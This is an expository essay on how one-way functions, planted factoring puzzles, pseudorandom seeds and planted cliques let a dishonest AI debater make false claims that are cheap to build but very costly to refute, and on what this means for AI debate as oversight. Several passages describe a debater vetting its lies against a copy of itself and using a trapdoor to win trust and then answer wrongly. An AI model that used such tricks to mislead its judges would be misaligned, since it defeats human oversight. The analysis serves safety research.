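# One-way functions and planted hard instances as models of cheaply built falsehoods

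## Turning a hard puzzle into a false claim

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. The standard candidate is the multiplication of two large primes. A computer can find the product in a fraction of a second, but recovering the primes from it can take years. Cryptographers build codes and signatures on such functions, which can also be used to construct false claims. Someone who has just multiplied two primes can claim that the product has no prime factor in a range that contains one of them. To refute the claim, a listener has to find that factor.

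This matters for AI debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, because debate only works if false claims are easier to refute than to make and defend.

### AI debate

People who train an AI system have to tell it which of its answers are good, and some answers are too complicated for them to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to handle this. Two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's holiday example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears just one of the hundreds of lines of argument that bear on the choice. Beth Barnes,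 who ran early debate experiments with human debaters, described this on the podcast AXRP as taking one path down a tree of claims until it reaches something a human can check.

A second example from Irving and his co-authors, with numbers added here, shows how much this can help a weak judge. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater must say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and the two counts must add up to 170. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of the debater's counts is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the debater must split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without counting any primes.

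To name the wrong half, the opponent has to know the right counts, and for numbers of *n* binary digits the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps. Their main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, a judge limited to a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most some fixed power of the input's length, can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. Real debaters have limited computing power, and the limit is probably the same for both, since Barnes expected the two sides to be copies of one model.

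The proposal therefore depends on an assumption that the theorem does not prove. The 2018 paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper acknowledges that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Three costs

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the complexity theory of debate, uses "harder" in a computational sense. We can then distinguish three quantities. The building effort is the computation needed to make a false claim, the refuting effort is the computation needed to show that it is false, and the proving effort is the computation needed to show that a corresponding claim of the same kind is true in a case where it holds.

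The important things are the ratio of the computation needed to refute a lie to the computation needed to build it, and how that ratio changes as the questions get bigger. A refutation that takes a year of computing is a serious worry if the lie took a second to construct, but not a great one if the lie took two years. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe the bad case, in which the dishonest debater has an efficient strategy and the honest one must solve an intractable problem to win. They aim for a debate in which the honest side needs about as much computation as its opponent, which would keep the ratio close to one.

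The difficulty of proving true claims matters because a judge can choose which side bears the burden of proof. If true claims are easy to prove, the judge can ignore any claim made without a proof, and it doesn't matter how hard false claims are to refute. But the same rule rejects honest debaters along with liars when true claims are hard to prove.

The way a debater lays out an argument can greatly change how much work it takes to refute, even if the conclusion is the same. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debater who supports a finding by saying that most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and agree. Suppose the debater lists 66 papers, but there is in fact no majority. Then at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 are bad. A refuter who checks one at random has about one chance in four of hitting a bad one, so a handful of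 checks will usually be enough. If the debater lists only 50, a single bad paper is enough to overturn the majority, and the refuter may have to check all 50 to find it.

### Witnesses

Some claims are about existence, for example that a given number has a prime factor between 90 and 110, or that a network contains twenty people who all know each other. The person making such a claim can settle it by producing the thing. Complexity theorists call this data a witness, and NP is the class of questions in which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time.

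Checking a witness can take far less work than finding one. In September 2026 Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit public challenge number that is the product of two primes, and published the primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Each has 135 digits, so anyone can confirm the result with one multiplication, which takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding the primes took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of work on a single graphics processor, even with the AI model Claude adapting the factoring software.

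A claim can also be that something does not exist. A single witness then refutes the claim instead of proving it. But somebody has to find that witness, and a failed search doesn't prove the claim unless it covered every possibility.

The construction follows from these two facts. The maker first chooses a witness, then builds a puzzle around it that gives no useful hint of where the witness is. They keep the witness secret and assert that the puzzle has no solution. The maker knows this claim is false because they planted the solution, but a refuter has to solve the puzzle from scratch.

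The maker must know the solution. Someone who picked a hard-looking puzzle at random and denied that it had a solution would not know whether the denial was false. Being a copy of the maker does not help the refuter. Two copies of one model have the same skill, but if one privately draws two primes at random, the other does not know which ones.

### A toy case: 10,403

Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 by hand takes nine single-digit multiplications and a few additions, and gives 10,403. Anyone who has done this can then make the false claim that 10,403 has no prime factor between 90 and 110.

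A refuter with no special knowledge can skip the even numbers and try 91, 93, 95, 97, 99 and 101. The first five leave remainders, and 101 divides exactly. Refuting the lie takes six long divisions, which is more work than the one multiplication used to build it, but the difference is too small to matter.

(Why the range? Because the simpler lie, that 10,403 has no factors apart from 1 and itself, is cheap to refute at any size. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without revealing a single factor. They do not show where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate a problem in debate with a 2048-bit relative of this trick, while doubting that this particular example would cause real trouble.)

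To measure the work needed to prove the claim, we need a number for which it is true, such as 10,397. The slow proof is to divide by all five primes in the range, 97, 101, 103, 107 and 109, and find a remainder each time. The quick proof is to write 10,397 = 37 × 281 and note that both factors are prime, so there are no other prime factors. The liar cannot copy the quick proof, because the full factorisation of 10,403 would show that the claim is false. A judge could therefore demand factorisations from everyone, which works very well for numbers that the honest side built itself. For other numbers, the quick proof is still quick to check but slow to find, because finding it means factoring the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concentrate on questions that have a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no, but many claims of absence have no known short proof.

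We can replace 100 with a larger power of ten, choose two primes at random within 10 per cent of it, multiply them, and claim that the product has no prime factor in that range.

| Size of the primes | Single-digit multiplications for the maker | Odd numbers in the range for the refuter |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 9 | 10 |
| about $10^5$ | 36 | 10,000 |
| about $10^{10}$ | 121 | $10^9$ |
| about $10^{50}$ | 2,601 | $10^{49}$ |

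The maker's work grows with the square of the number of digits. Each extra digit multiplies the refuter's list by ten. (The maker also has to find the primes, which adds to the bill but not by much: roughly one in 310 of the numbers with 135 digits is prime, and testing each candidate is fast.)

The table overstates the refuter's work, since nobody factors large numbers by trying every divisor. The best known methods take far fewer steps, though the number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number would take about ten billion times as much effort to factor as RSA-260, an 862-bit number factored that September. Multiplying the primes by the school method takes the maker less than six times as much work for the larger number.

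Cook's estimate assumes today's factoring algorithms and no useful quantum computer. Nobody has proved that a fast factoring method doesn't exist. The broader P versus NP question, whether every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, was still open in December 2026, as Eisele notes. If the answer were yes, refuters could also find witnesses in polynomial time. In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected rumours that an AI lab had a practical polynomial-time factoring method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), though he thought leading labs might hold other undisclosed results in cryptography.

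### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

There is a much faster way to refute the claim about 10,403. The square of 102 is 10,404, so 10,403 equals 102² − 1², or (102 − 1) × (102 + 1), which gives both primes, 101 and 103, without any division. This method finds the factors almost at once whenever the two primes are very close together. For two primes drawn at random from the ranges in the table, it typically saves only a constant factor, and the work still multiplies by ten with each digit.

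The maker of 10,403 therefore picked an easy instance of a hard problem, which is possible because a problem can be hard in the worst case without being hard on average. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instance. It is hard on average, for a given way of drawing instances at random, if every fast algorithm fails on typical instances. Finding a factor of a random number is easy half the time, because half of all numbers are even. But finding a factor of a product of two large random primes seems to be nearly always hard.

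A liar needs the second kind of hardness. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explains why with a story about the schoolteacher who asked the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can show to the class. If hard instances exist but are themselves hard to find, Grouse might spend longer finding a problem than Gauss spends solving it. He might need a week to find one that occupies Gauss for a day, and a year to find one that occupies him for a month. More generally, when a problem is easy on average in Impagliazzo's sense, someone who looks for hard instances by random sampling gains at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

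Suppose instead that hard instances are easy to produce, but only without their solutions. Gauss can't solve the problem, but Grouse has no solution to show the class either. Grouse wins only if he can start from a solution and construct a problem that is hard for everyone else, which a one-way function lets him do. This is why the definition requires the function to be hard to invert on random inputs. Levin, in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, likewise asks for a function that is hard to invert on a noticeable fraction of instances, not just one.

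These two kinds of hardness are easy to confuse when thinking about very capable AI. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a "superhuman" system is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in NP. That is a good reason to expect that some questions will be too hard for any debater, but it is no reason to think that a dishonest debater can produce such questions on demand and already know the answers.

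### Which gaps an overseer can pay for

Suppose that refuting a lie always takes ten times as much work as building it. An overseer can close this constant-factor gap by giving the refuting side ten times the computing power, or ten times as long to think. That is a large increase, but the overseer can plan for it, and the factor stays at ten when the questions get harder.

If the gap instead grows faster than any polynomial, refuting the claim will eventually take more computation than any limit the overseer sets as a fixed power of the problem's size, whether $n^2$, $n^{10}$ or $n^{100}$. The liar chooses the size, so he can make the problem large enough to exceed the limit. If the refuter receives a thousand times more computing power, the maker in the table can offset it by adding three digits to each prime. For 51-digit primes, this takes about 300 extra single-digit multiplications.

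The overseer also cannot treat this as a rare emergency. Spending thirty years of processor time on one famous number is tolerable, but training by debate runs the game many times. It also rewards a debater that wins with a trick of this kind, which encourages the debater to use the trick again.

Polynomial gaps lie between these two. Theorists often consider them manageable, but an overseer may well not. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises this problem for arguments that an AI system has to break into steps a human can judge. The human version of a computation may be only polynomially longer than the system's own and still be far too long to write down. A million steps become a trillion if the length grows with the square, and a billion billion if it grows with the cube.

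## What follows if one-way functions exist

A one-way function would let a liar build falsehoods that take much more work to expose than to build, with a gap that grows faster than any polynomial, too fast for an overseer to keep up. Nobody has proved that such a function exists. A proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, because if the two were equal, an efficient algorithm could invert every function that is easy to compute. The results below therefore all depend on an assumption, and a central question is which assumption a liar needs.

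### The definition

Take a function $f$ from strings of bits to strings of bits. It is one-way if some algorithm computes $f(x)$ in polynomial time and if, for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$ and every polynomial $p$,

$$\Pr\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right] < \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

for all large enough $n$. Here $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, and the probability also covers the coin flips that $A$ makes.

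The inverter succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as $x$. If it had to recover $x$ itself, a function that sends every input to 0 would count as one-way. The bound means the inverter's chance of success eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Cryptographers call such a chance negligible, and it stays negligible even if the inverter is run a polynomial number of times.

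The weaker condition that Levin uses, failure on a noticeable share of inputs, turns out to be enough. If every inverter fails on at least 1 per cent of inputs, the maker can apply $f$ to a thousand independent inputs and ask for all thousand answers. An inverter that attacks them one by one succeeds with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. (It takes more work to show that no cleverer inverter does much better, but that is also true.)

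### Problems that come with their answers

One-way functions exist exactly when solved-instance samplers exist. A solved-instance sampler is an efficient randomised program that outputs a problem together with a witness, where no efficient algorithm given only the problem can find a witness with more than negligible probability. Professor Grouse, in Impagliazzo's story, could use one to produce a problem that Gauss couldn't solve and whose answer Grouse could show to the class.

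Suppose first that $f$ is one-way. A sampler draws a random $x$ and outputs the pair $(f(x), x)$. The problem is to find an input that $f$ maps to $f(x)$, and $x$ is the witness. Anyone can check the witness by computing $f$ once, but solving the problem means inverting $f$.

Now suppose we have a sampler whose coin flips, $r$, determine the pair it outputs. Let $g(r)$ be the problem in that pair, without the witness. This function is easy to compute. An efficient algorithm that inverted $g$ would take a problem and find coin flips $r'$, perhaps different from $r$, that lead to the same problem. Running the sampler on $r'$ would then output the problem with a valid witness. No efficient algorithm can find such a witness, so $g$ is one-way.

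This question goes back to the CRYPTO conference of 1988, where Abadi, Allender and colleagues gave both halves of this argument in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (1990). They called the samplers "invulnerable generators" and proposed using them for identity checks, in which a user receives a secret solution to a public formula and proves who they are by showing that they know it. A liar can use the same set-up. *Generating Hard, Certified Elements of NP-Complete Sets* (1989) frames the same question as whether generating certified members of a set is easier than certifying membership.

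The second half of the proof also applies to liars in a world without one-way functions. Suppose a debater has an efficient method for turning coin flips into claims that are always false. If there are no one-way functions, the opponent can run the method backwards on typical claims (strictly speaking, at infinitely many sizes) to find coin flips that produce the claim at hand. The judge can then rerun the method on those coin flips and check that it produces the claim. The opponent has to know the method, as a copy of the liar presumably would, and the judge has to accept that it only produces falsehoods. Under those conditions, a one-way function is necessary as well as sufficient for falsehoods that are easy to build but hard to expose.

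### Plants that show

It is easy to build a sampler whose problems look hard to solve but aren't. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true", and a clause holds if at least one of its three parts does. The problem is to find values for the variables that make every clause hold. The natural sampler picks secret values first, then adds random clauses that hold under them.

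For any three variables there are eight possible clauses, and the secret values violate one of them. In the other seven, each variable appears four times with its secret value and three times with the opposite one. A solver can therefore pick the value that appears more often for each variable. With $n$ variables and somewhat more than $n \ln n$ clauses, this almost always recovers every secret value.

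The maker can try to repair the sampler by also dropping the clause in which all three parts are right. Each variable then appears three times each way, so counting single variables no longer helps. But any two given parts disagree in four of the six remaining clauses, with one right and the other wrong. A solver who counts pairs can break the new sampler once there are somewhat more than $n^2 \ln n$ clauses. Abadi and colleagues also describe a sampler for a problem about sums of whole numbers, but that sampler fails against a much more sophisticated algorithm. Planted cliques raise the same difficulty, because the maker has to hide a solution without changing the puzzle's statistics.

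Two of their theorems help the liar, though. One is that if any problem in NP has an invulnerable generator, then so does SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula. The liar therefore doesn't need to know which problems are hard. The proof builds a universal generator that simulates every sampler program, each at its own set of sizes, and translates their outputs into formulas. If any sampler produces hard instances, some of the formulas this generator produces will be hard too.

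The other theorem turns a slightly hard sampler into a very hard one. The maker generates a puzzle, runs a solver on it, and discards the puzzle if the solver succeeds. If every solver fails on at least a share $\alpha$ of the original puzzles, one round of this raises the share to $2\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Starting from one half, repeated rounds raise it to two thirds, then four fifths, then eight ninths. A debater who faces a copy of itself could do much the same by privately trying to refute each of its lies and using only those it fails to refute.

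### "No seed produces this string"

The strongest version of the cheap falsehood uses a pseudorandom generator. This is an efficient function $G$ that takes a random seed of $n$ bits and outputs a longer string, here of $2n$ bits, that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. In symbols, for every efficient test $D$ that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(y) = 1]\right|$$

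is negligible, where $s$ is a random seed and $y$ is a random string of $2n$ bits. Levin showed that such generators exist exactly when some function stays hard to invert on the results of applying it many times over. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed that any one-way function is enough.

The claim "no seed produces this string" is false of every output of $G$ but almost certainly true of a random string of the same length. There are $2^n$ seeds, so $G$ has at most $2^n$ different outputs among the $2^{2n}$ strings of that length, and a random string has a seed with probability at most $2^n / 2^{2n} = 2^{-n}$. With 10-bit seeds, at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings have a seed. With 128-bit seeds, the probability is at most about 3 in $10^{39}$.

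An efficient judge who could tell these cases apart would break the generator. Any efficient procedure the judge uses to accept or reject the claim is itself a test $D$, so it must accept the claim about equally often for random strings and for generated ones. If it accepts 99 per cent of the true claims, it also accepts 99 per cent of the lies, to within a negligible difference. If half the claims are lies, the judge is therefore right only about half the time. Advice from an efficient opponent who doesn't know the seed doesn't help, because the judge and the opponent together are a larger efficient test.

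Building this lie takes one run of $G$. Refuting it requires finding a seed, and the obvious way is to try up to $2^n$ of them. No efficient opponent can find one even 1 per cent of the time. If one could, we could run it on any string and check the seed it returned. The check would succeed on 1 per cent of generated strings and almost no random ones, which would again break the generator. Levin uses this counting step to prove that generators require a one-way function.

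This case is worse than the claim about prime factors because the truth is harder to prove. Factoring is in both NP and co-NP, as O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) note in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, so a short proof exists whichever way the answer goes. Nobody knows a comparable proof that a typical random string has no seed, so the judge cannot reasonably demand one.

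### What a trapdoor adds

A maker with only a one-way function knows the answers only to the puzzles he built. If somebody else picks an $x$ and gives him $f(x)$, he can't invert it any more easily than anyone else can. A trapdoor removes this limit because it is secret information that lets its holder invert the function on any output.

RSA, the encryption scheme named after Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the usual example, and the number 10,403 from the toy case can illustrate it. Anyone can encrypt the message 5 by raising it to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and taking the remainder after division by 10,403, which is 5,304. Raising 5,304 to the power 8,743 and taking the remainder again recovers 5. The exponent 8,743 works because $7 \times 8{,}743$ is one more than a multiple of $100 \times 102$, where each factor is one less than a secret prime. Anyone who knows the primes can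 find 8,743 quickly. Hall (2026) explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that decrypting requires the primes, while encrypting requires only their product.

The liar in the earlier examples did not need this, because he chose what to lie about and could limit himself to puzzles whose answers he had planted.

Letting the judge choose the questions gives some protection against planted puzzles, but not if one of the debaters supplied the function. Suppose the judge picks a random encrypted number and asks whether the original number was even. A debater with only a one-way function has to guess, like the opponent, but a debater who designed the key knows the right answer and can give the wrong one on whichever questions he likes. He can first build a reputation by correctly decrypting a hundred test messages, which anyone can verify by encrypting them again.

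### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper sorts the possibilities into five worlds, which Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) lists in order of increasing hardness. Nobody knows which one we live in. The right-hand column applies each world to liars.

| World | What is true there | What a liar can build cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy even in the worst case | No puzzle that stays hard |
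| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but typical ones are easy | Only puzzles about as hard to find as to solve, up to a polynomial |
| Pessiland | Typical instances are hard, but there are no one-way functions | Hard puzzles whose answers he doesn't know |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Hard puzzles whose answers he knows |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | The same, with trapdoors |

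Levin's notation makes the boundary of Pessiland precise. The solver must invert one function, $f$, on strings produced by another, $h$. In Pessiland, some $f$ is hard to invert on the outputs of some efficient $h$, but never when $h$ is $f$ itself, the case where the maker starts from the answer.

Pessiland is bad for cryptographers because it has plenty of intractable problems but no way to build a code out of them. For an overseer worried about deliberate lies, it looks better than Minicrypt. A debater in Pessiland who denies that a hard puzzle has a solution is only guessing. If half of such puzzles have solutions, he is wrong half the time, and he can't arrange to be wrong more often when that would suit him. Questions that defeat every debater would still exist, so the overseer would still get no answer to some of them.

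### Turning hard problems into solved ones

One way to rule out Pessiland would be to modify a sampler that outputs hard instances of a problem so that it outputs their solutions too. Livne (2009), in *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness*, shows that no generic method of a certain kind can do this. The new sampler has to produce each instance at least $1/q(n)$ times as often as the old one, for some polynomial $q$, so that the hardness carries over. For any polynomial limit on the new sampler's coin flips, Livne constructs a hard problem and a sampler for it that cannot be modified in this way.

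A solution to one of Livne's puzzles contains coin flips that would make the modified sampler output each neighbouring puzzle (the same puzzle with one bit flipped) along with its solution. Anyone who had the modified sampler could start from a random solved puzzle and change it into any target puzzle one bit at a time, getting a solution at each step. The problem would then be easy, which contradicts the assumption that it is hard.

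The theorem is limited in that it fixes the maximum number of coin flips in advance, and checking a solution to Livne's problem takes slightly more than polynomial time, so the problem isn't in NP. The conversion may still be possible for every problem in NP. The theorem also isn't evidence that we live in Pessiland, because Livne's assumption holds if one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that rearrange the strings of each length), and Pessiland has no one-way functions.

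Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, assume only that some NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithm in the worst case. For any polynomial time limit $t(n)$, they build a sampler that produces formulas together with satisfying assignments. At infinitely many sizes, every solver that keeps to the limit fails on these formulas more than two thirds of the time. The sampler also runs in polynomial time, but it is allowed longer than $t(n)$.

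They use the solver to find its own mistakes. They give it a formula that encodes the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of size $n$ on which this solver fails". If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the assignment encodes a formula on which it fails, along with that formula's solution. If the statement is true but the solver finds no satisfying assignment, it has failed on the formula it was given, which is satisfiable. They still need a solution to that formula, which they get by arranging the formulas so that a failure at one size helps to solve a later one.

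From this sampler they build what they call quasi-one-way functions. Computing one may take longer than the adversary has, but the adversary can still check a proposed answer. This is enough for Professor Grouse, who is willing to spend a month on a problem that Gauss will give up on after a week.

A debate overseer should be much less troubled by a quasi one-way function than by a true one. Building the lie takes longer than the solver's time limit, so the solver's failure doesn't rule out a refutation by an opponent with as much computing time as the liar. Quasi one-way functions matter if the liar has far more computing power than the opponent. Even then, the claim about seeds doesn't automatically follow, because Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the standard "black-box" way of turning one-way functions into pseudorandom generators fails for quasi one-way functions.

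A third approach keeps the maker efficient but adds a powerful assumption, that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation is a randomised way of scrambling programs without changing what they compute. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Ilango and Lombardi's *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (FOCS 2025) presents obfuscation as a general way to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness.

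They start from an earlier result. If obfuscation exists and SAT is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist. To see why, let $Z$ be a program that outputs 0 on every input, and let $f(r)$ be the scrambled version of $Z$ that results from coin flips $r$. Suppose that an algorithm could invert $f$. We could then take any program $C$ that outputs 0 or 1 and find out whether it ever outputs 1, which is a form of SAT:

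1. Pad $Z$ to the size of $C$, scramble $C$, and give the result to the inverter.
2. If $C$ never outputs 1, it computes the same function as $Z$. The inverter cannot tell that anything is different, so it finds coin flips that turn $Z$ into this scrambled program.
3. If $C$ does output 1 somewhere, no such coin flips exist, because scrambling never changes what a program computes.

The inverter's success or failure gives the answer for every $C$, so an inverter that works only on average would solve SAT in the worst case.

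Ilango and Lombardi quantify this. They assume a strong form of obfuscation and that SAT takes nearly brute-force time in the worst case. From these assumptions they obtain families of one-way functions that an algorithm running for $T$ steps can invert with probability at most $T/2^n$, up to a polynomial factor. Guessing $T$ inputs at random does about that well. If refuting SAT formulas is also nearly as hard as brute force, they get pseudorandom generators of the same quality. Each extra bit in the liar's seed would then roughly double the time needed to refute the claim "no seed produces this string".

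None of this rules out Heuristica or Pessiland. Ilango and Lombardi point out that every known construction of obfuscation rests on assumptions that already imply average-case hardness, so the earlier result seems circular as an argument that such hardness exists. They add a way to go from moderate hardness to nearly the maximum.

### The price of a 2048-bit lie

In the factoring example, the liar needs two random primes of 1,024 bits each to make a 2048-bit product. About one odd number in 355 of that size is prime. Testing a candidate takes roughly 1,500 multiplications of 1,024-bit numbers, so finding both primes takes about half a billion elementary processor multiplications. One laptop core can do this in around a second, and software that first discards candidates with small factors is several times faster. Multiplying the two primes by the school method adds only about 95,000 single-digit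 multiplications.

The public factoring record is still the 896-bit number that Weis factored with about 30 years of processor time. The best classical method, the general number field sieve, takes roughly

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps for a number $N$. Going from 896 to 2,048 bits multiplies this by about $3.5 \times 10^{10}$, the same figure that *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives. Thirty years becomes about a trillion. The liar's own work goes up by a factor of about 27, mostly because primes get rarer and each test gets longer.

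The trillion is only a rough estimate, because the formula leaves out a correction term that nobody knows exactly. Cook's estimate of ten billion, measured from the slightly smaller RSA-260, is nearly ten times lower than the formula gives from the same starting point. A factor of ten hardly affects a comparison between one second and a trillion years.

For small increases in length, the figures are less dramatic and probably more reliable. Thomé, one of the researchers who factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, told Hall that factoring RSA-260 should take about three times as much work. The ten extra digits add 8 per cent to the work of the liar's multiplication.

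AI has somewhat reduced the resources needed to attack RSA, and not only for RSA-896. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents found two attacks on 1024-bit keys that need fewer resources, and that 2048-bit keys remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's three factoring records to faster engineering, not new mathematics. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, finds no break of RSA in the lattice results that Anthropic published in November.

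Models that learn to factor from examples are much further behind. O'Donoghue and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on products of two primes and gave it one attempt at each of 15,523 new 68-bit numbers. Even with an algebraic method to complete its partial answers, it factored only one. The computation needed for a given accuracy grew exponentially with the number of bits, faster than it does for the number field sieve. A debater trained this way would not learn a refutation that takes little computation just by seeing many products.

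With a large quantum computer, the time needed to refute the lie would no longer grow faster than the time needed to build it. Shor's algorithm factors a number in time that grows with about the cube of the number's length, while the liar's search for primes takes time that grows with about the fourth power.

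## Planted cliques: the cost of hiding and of finding

Factoring has a lot of mathematical structure, which Shor's algorithm exploits. A liar who doesn't want to rely on number theory can hide a secret in random noise instead. One way to do this, which complexity theorists have studied for more than thirty years, is to take a random network of people and secretly add connections so that all the members of a chosen group know each other.

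### Hiding the clique

Take $n$ people and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. The result is a random graph, written $G(n, 1/2)$, in which the people are vertices and each acquaintance is an edge. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge.

Random graphs contain small cliques by luck. A set of $r$ vertices has $r(r-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of cliques of size $r$ is

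$$\binom{n}{r}\, 2^{-r(r-1)/2}.$$

This drops from very large to very small when $r$ is near $2\log_2 n$, which is about 40 for a million vertices. (That is only the leading term. The formula itself gives about 130 cliques of size 33 and a chance of about 1 in 2,000 of finding one of size 34, so the largest clique nearly always has 33 members.)

To plant a clique, the maker picks $k$ vertices at random and adds every missing edge between them. He then claims that the graph has no clique of size $k$. With a million vertices and $k = 200$, the expected number of such cliques in an unplanted random graph is less than $2^{-17{,}000}$. Like the claim "no seed produces this string", his claim is true of almost every random graph but false of every graph he has planted.

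Flipping the coins takes about 500 billion steps. Planting the clique involves only 19,900 pairs, about half of which already had an edge. A refuter who knew the 200 names could expose the lie by looking up those pairs, but she has to find the names first.

### Finding it

The simplest way to find the clique is to count each vertex's neighbours, since planting the clique gives its members extra ones. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, credit Kučera with observing that when $k$ is at least some constant times $\sqrt{n \log n}$, the $k$ vertices with the most neighbours are almost always the clique.

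It doesn't work for our clique of 200. An ordinary vertex in the million-vertex graph has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. A clique member was already joined to about half of the other 199 members, so planting the clique gives it only about 100 more neighbours, a fifth of a standard deviation. The 200 best-connected vertices each have over 1,700 more neighbours than average, mostly by chance. The clique would need roughly 8,500 members for them to stand out in this way.

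The spectral method combines evidence from all the clique's members. It represents the graph as a square table with a row and a column for every vertex, with +1 where there is an edge and −1 where there isn't. Multiplying the table by a list of numbers, one for each vertex, stretches some lists more than others. In a purely random table, the largest stretch is about $2\sqrt{n}$, or 2,000 here. Once $k$ is above $\sqrt{n}$, the clique and the noise together produce a larger stretch, about $k + n/k$, which a computer can find efficiently. Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used a version of this method in 1998 to recover cliques of at least $10\sqrt{n}$ members in about $n^3$ steps.

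A later method, message passing, repeatedly updates its estimate of whether each vertex is in the clique, using the estimates for the other vertices. According to Kunisky and Mao, it recovers cliques as small as about $0.61\sqrt{n}$ in little more time than it takes to read the graph. Our clique is smaller, with only $0.2\sqrt{n}$ members.

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also had a trick for small cliques. Suppose we already know five members. Every other member knows all five, but an outsider does so with probability only 1/32. If we throw out everybody who doesn't know all five, we are left with 195 members among about 31,250 outsiders. The square root of 31,250 is 177, so the spectral method can now detect the clique. (Four known members would leave 196 among 62,500, which is too few, because the square root of 62,500 is 250.)

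We don't know five members, so we have to guess. Five vertices picked blindly all belong to the clique about once in $3 \times 10^{18}$ tries. It is better to pick each new vertex from the common neighbours of those already picked, which halves the pool every time. The chance of success is then

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{199}{500{,}100} \times \frac{198}{250{,}150} \times \frac{197}{125{,}170} \times \frac{196}{62{,}680} \approx 3 \times 10^{-16},$$

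or very roughly one in $3 \times 10^{15}$ tries, each of which ends with a spectral calculation on a table of about a billion entries. With message passing, four members are enough and the number of tries falls to about $10^{13}$. Just reading the tables would still take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ steps, around 80 billion times as many as the maker's coin flips.

### How the gap grows

When $n$ is a million, 200 is both $0.2\sqrt{n}$ and about $n^{0.38}$. Which formula the maker uses for larger graphs makes a great difference.

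If he keeps $k$ at $0.2\sqrt{n}$, four guessed members are always enough for message passing, and the work grows as about $n^4$. Kunisky and Mao reduced this exponent to 3.25 in September 2026. Their algorithms count small shapes in the graph. Give each edge a score of +1, each missing edge −1, and each triangle the product of its three scores. Triangle scores cancel on average in a random graph, but every triangle inside the clique scores +1. More generally, for a shape with $v$ vertices the clique contributes about $k^v$ to the total and the noise is about $n^{v/2}$, so the signal relative to the noise is about

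$$\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^v.$$

When $k$ is below $\sqrt{n}$, each extra vertex in a shape weakens the signal. But there are more shapes of the larger size, and an algorithm can add up the evidence from all of them. The number of trees with $v$ vertices, suitably weighted, grows like $e^v$. This growth makes up for the weaker signal if $k$ is above $\sqrt{n/e}$, which is the same $0.61\sqrt{n}$ threshold as for message passing. Kunisky and Mao also count shapes slightly more tangled than trees. There are more of these, so the threshold falls to $0.332\sqrt{n}$. An algorithm can find smaller cliques by guessing some of their members.

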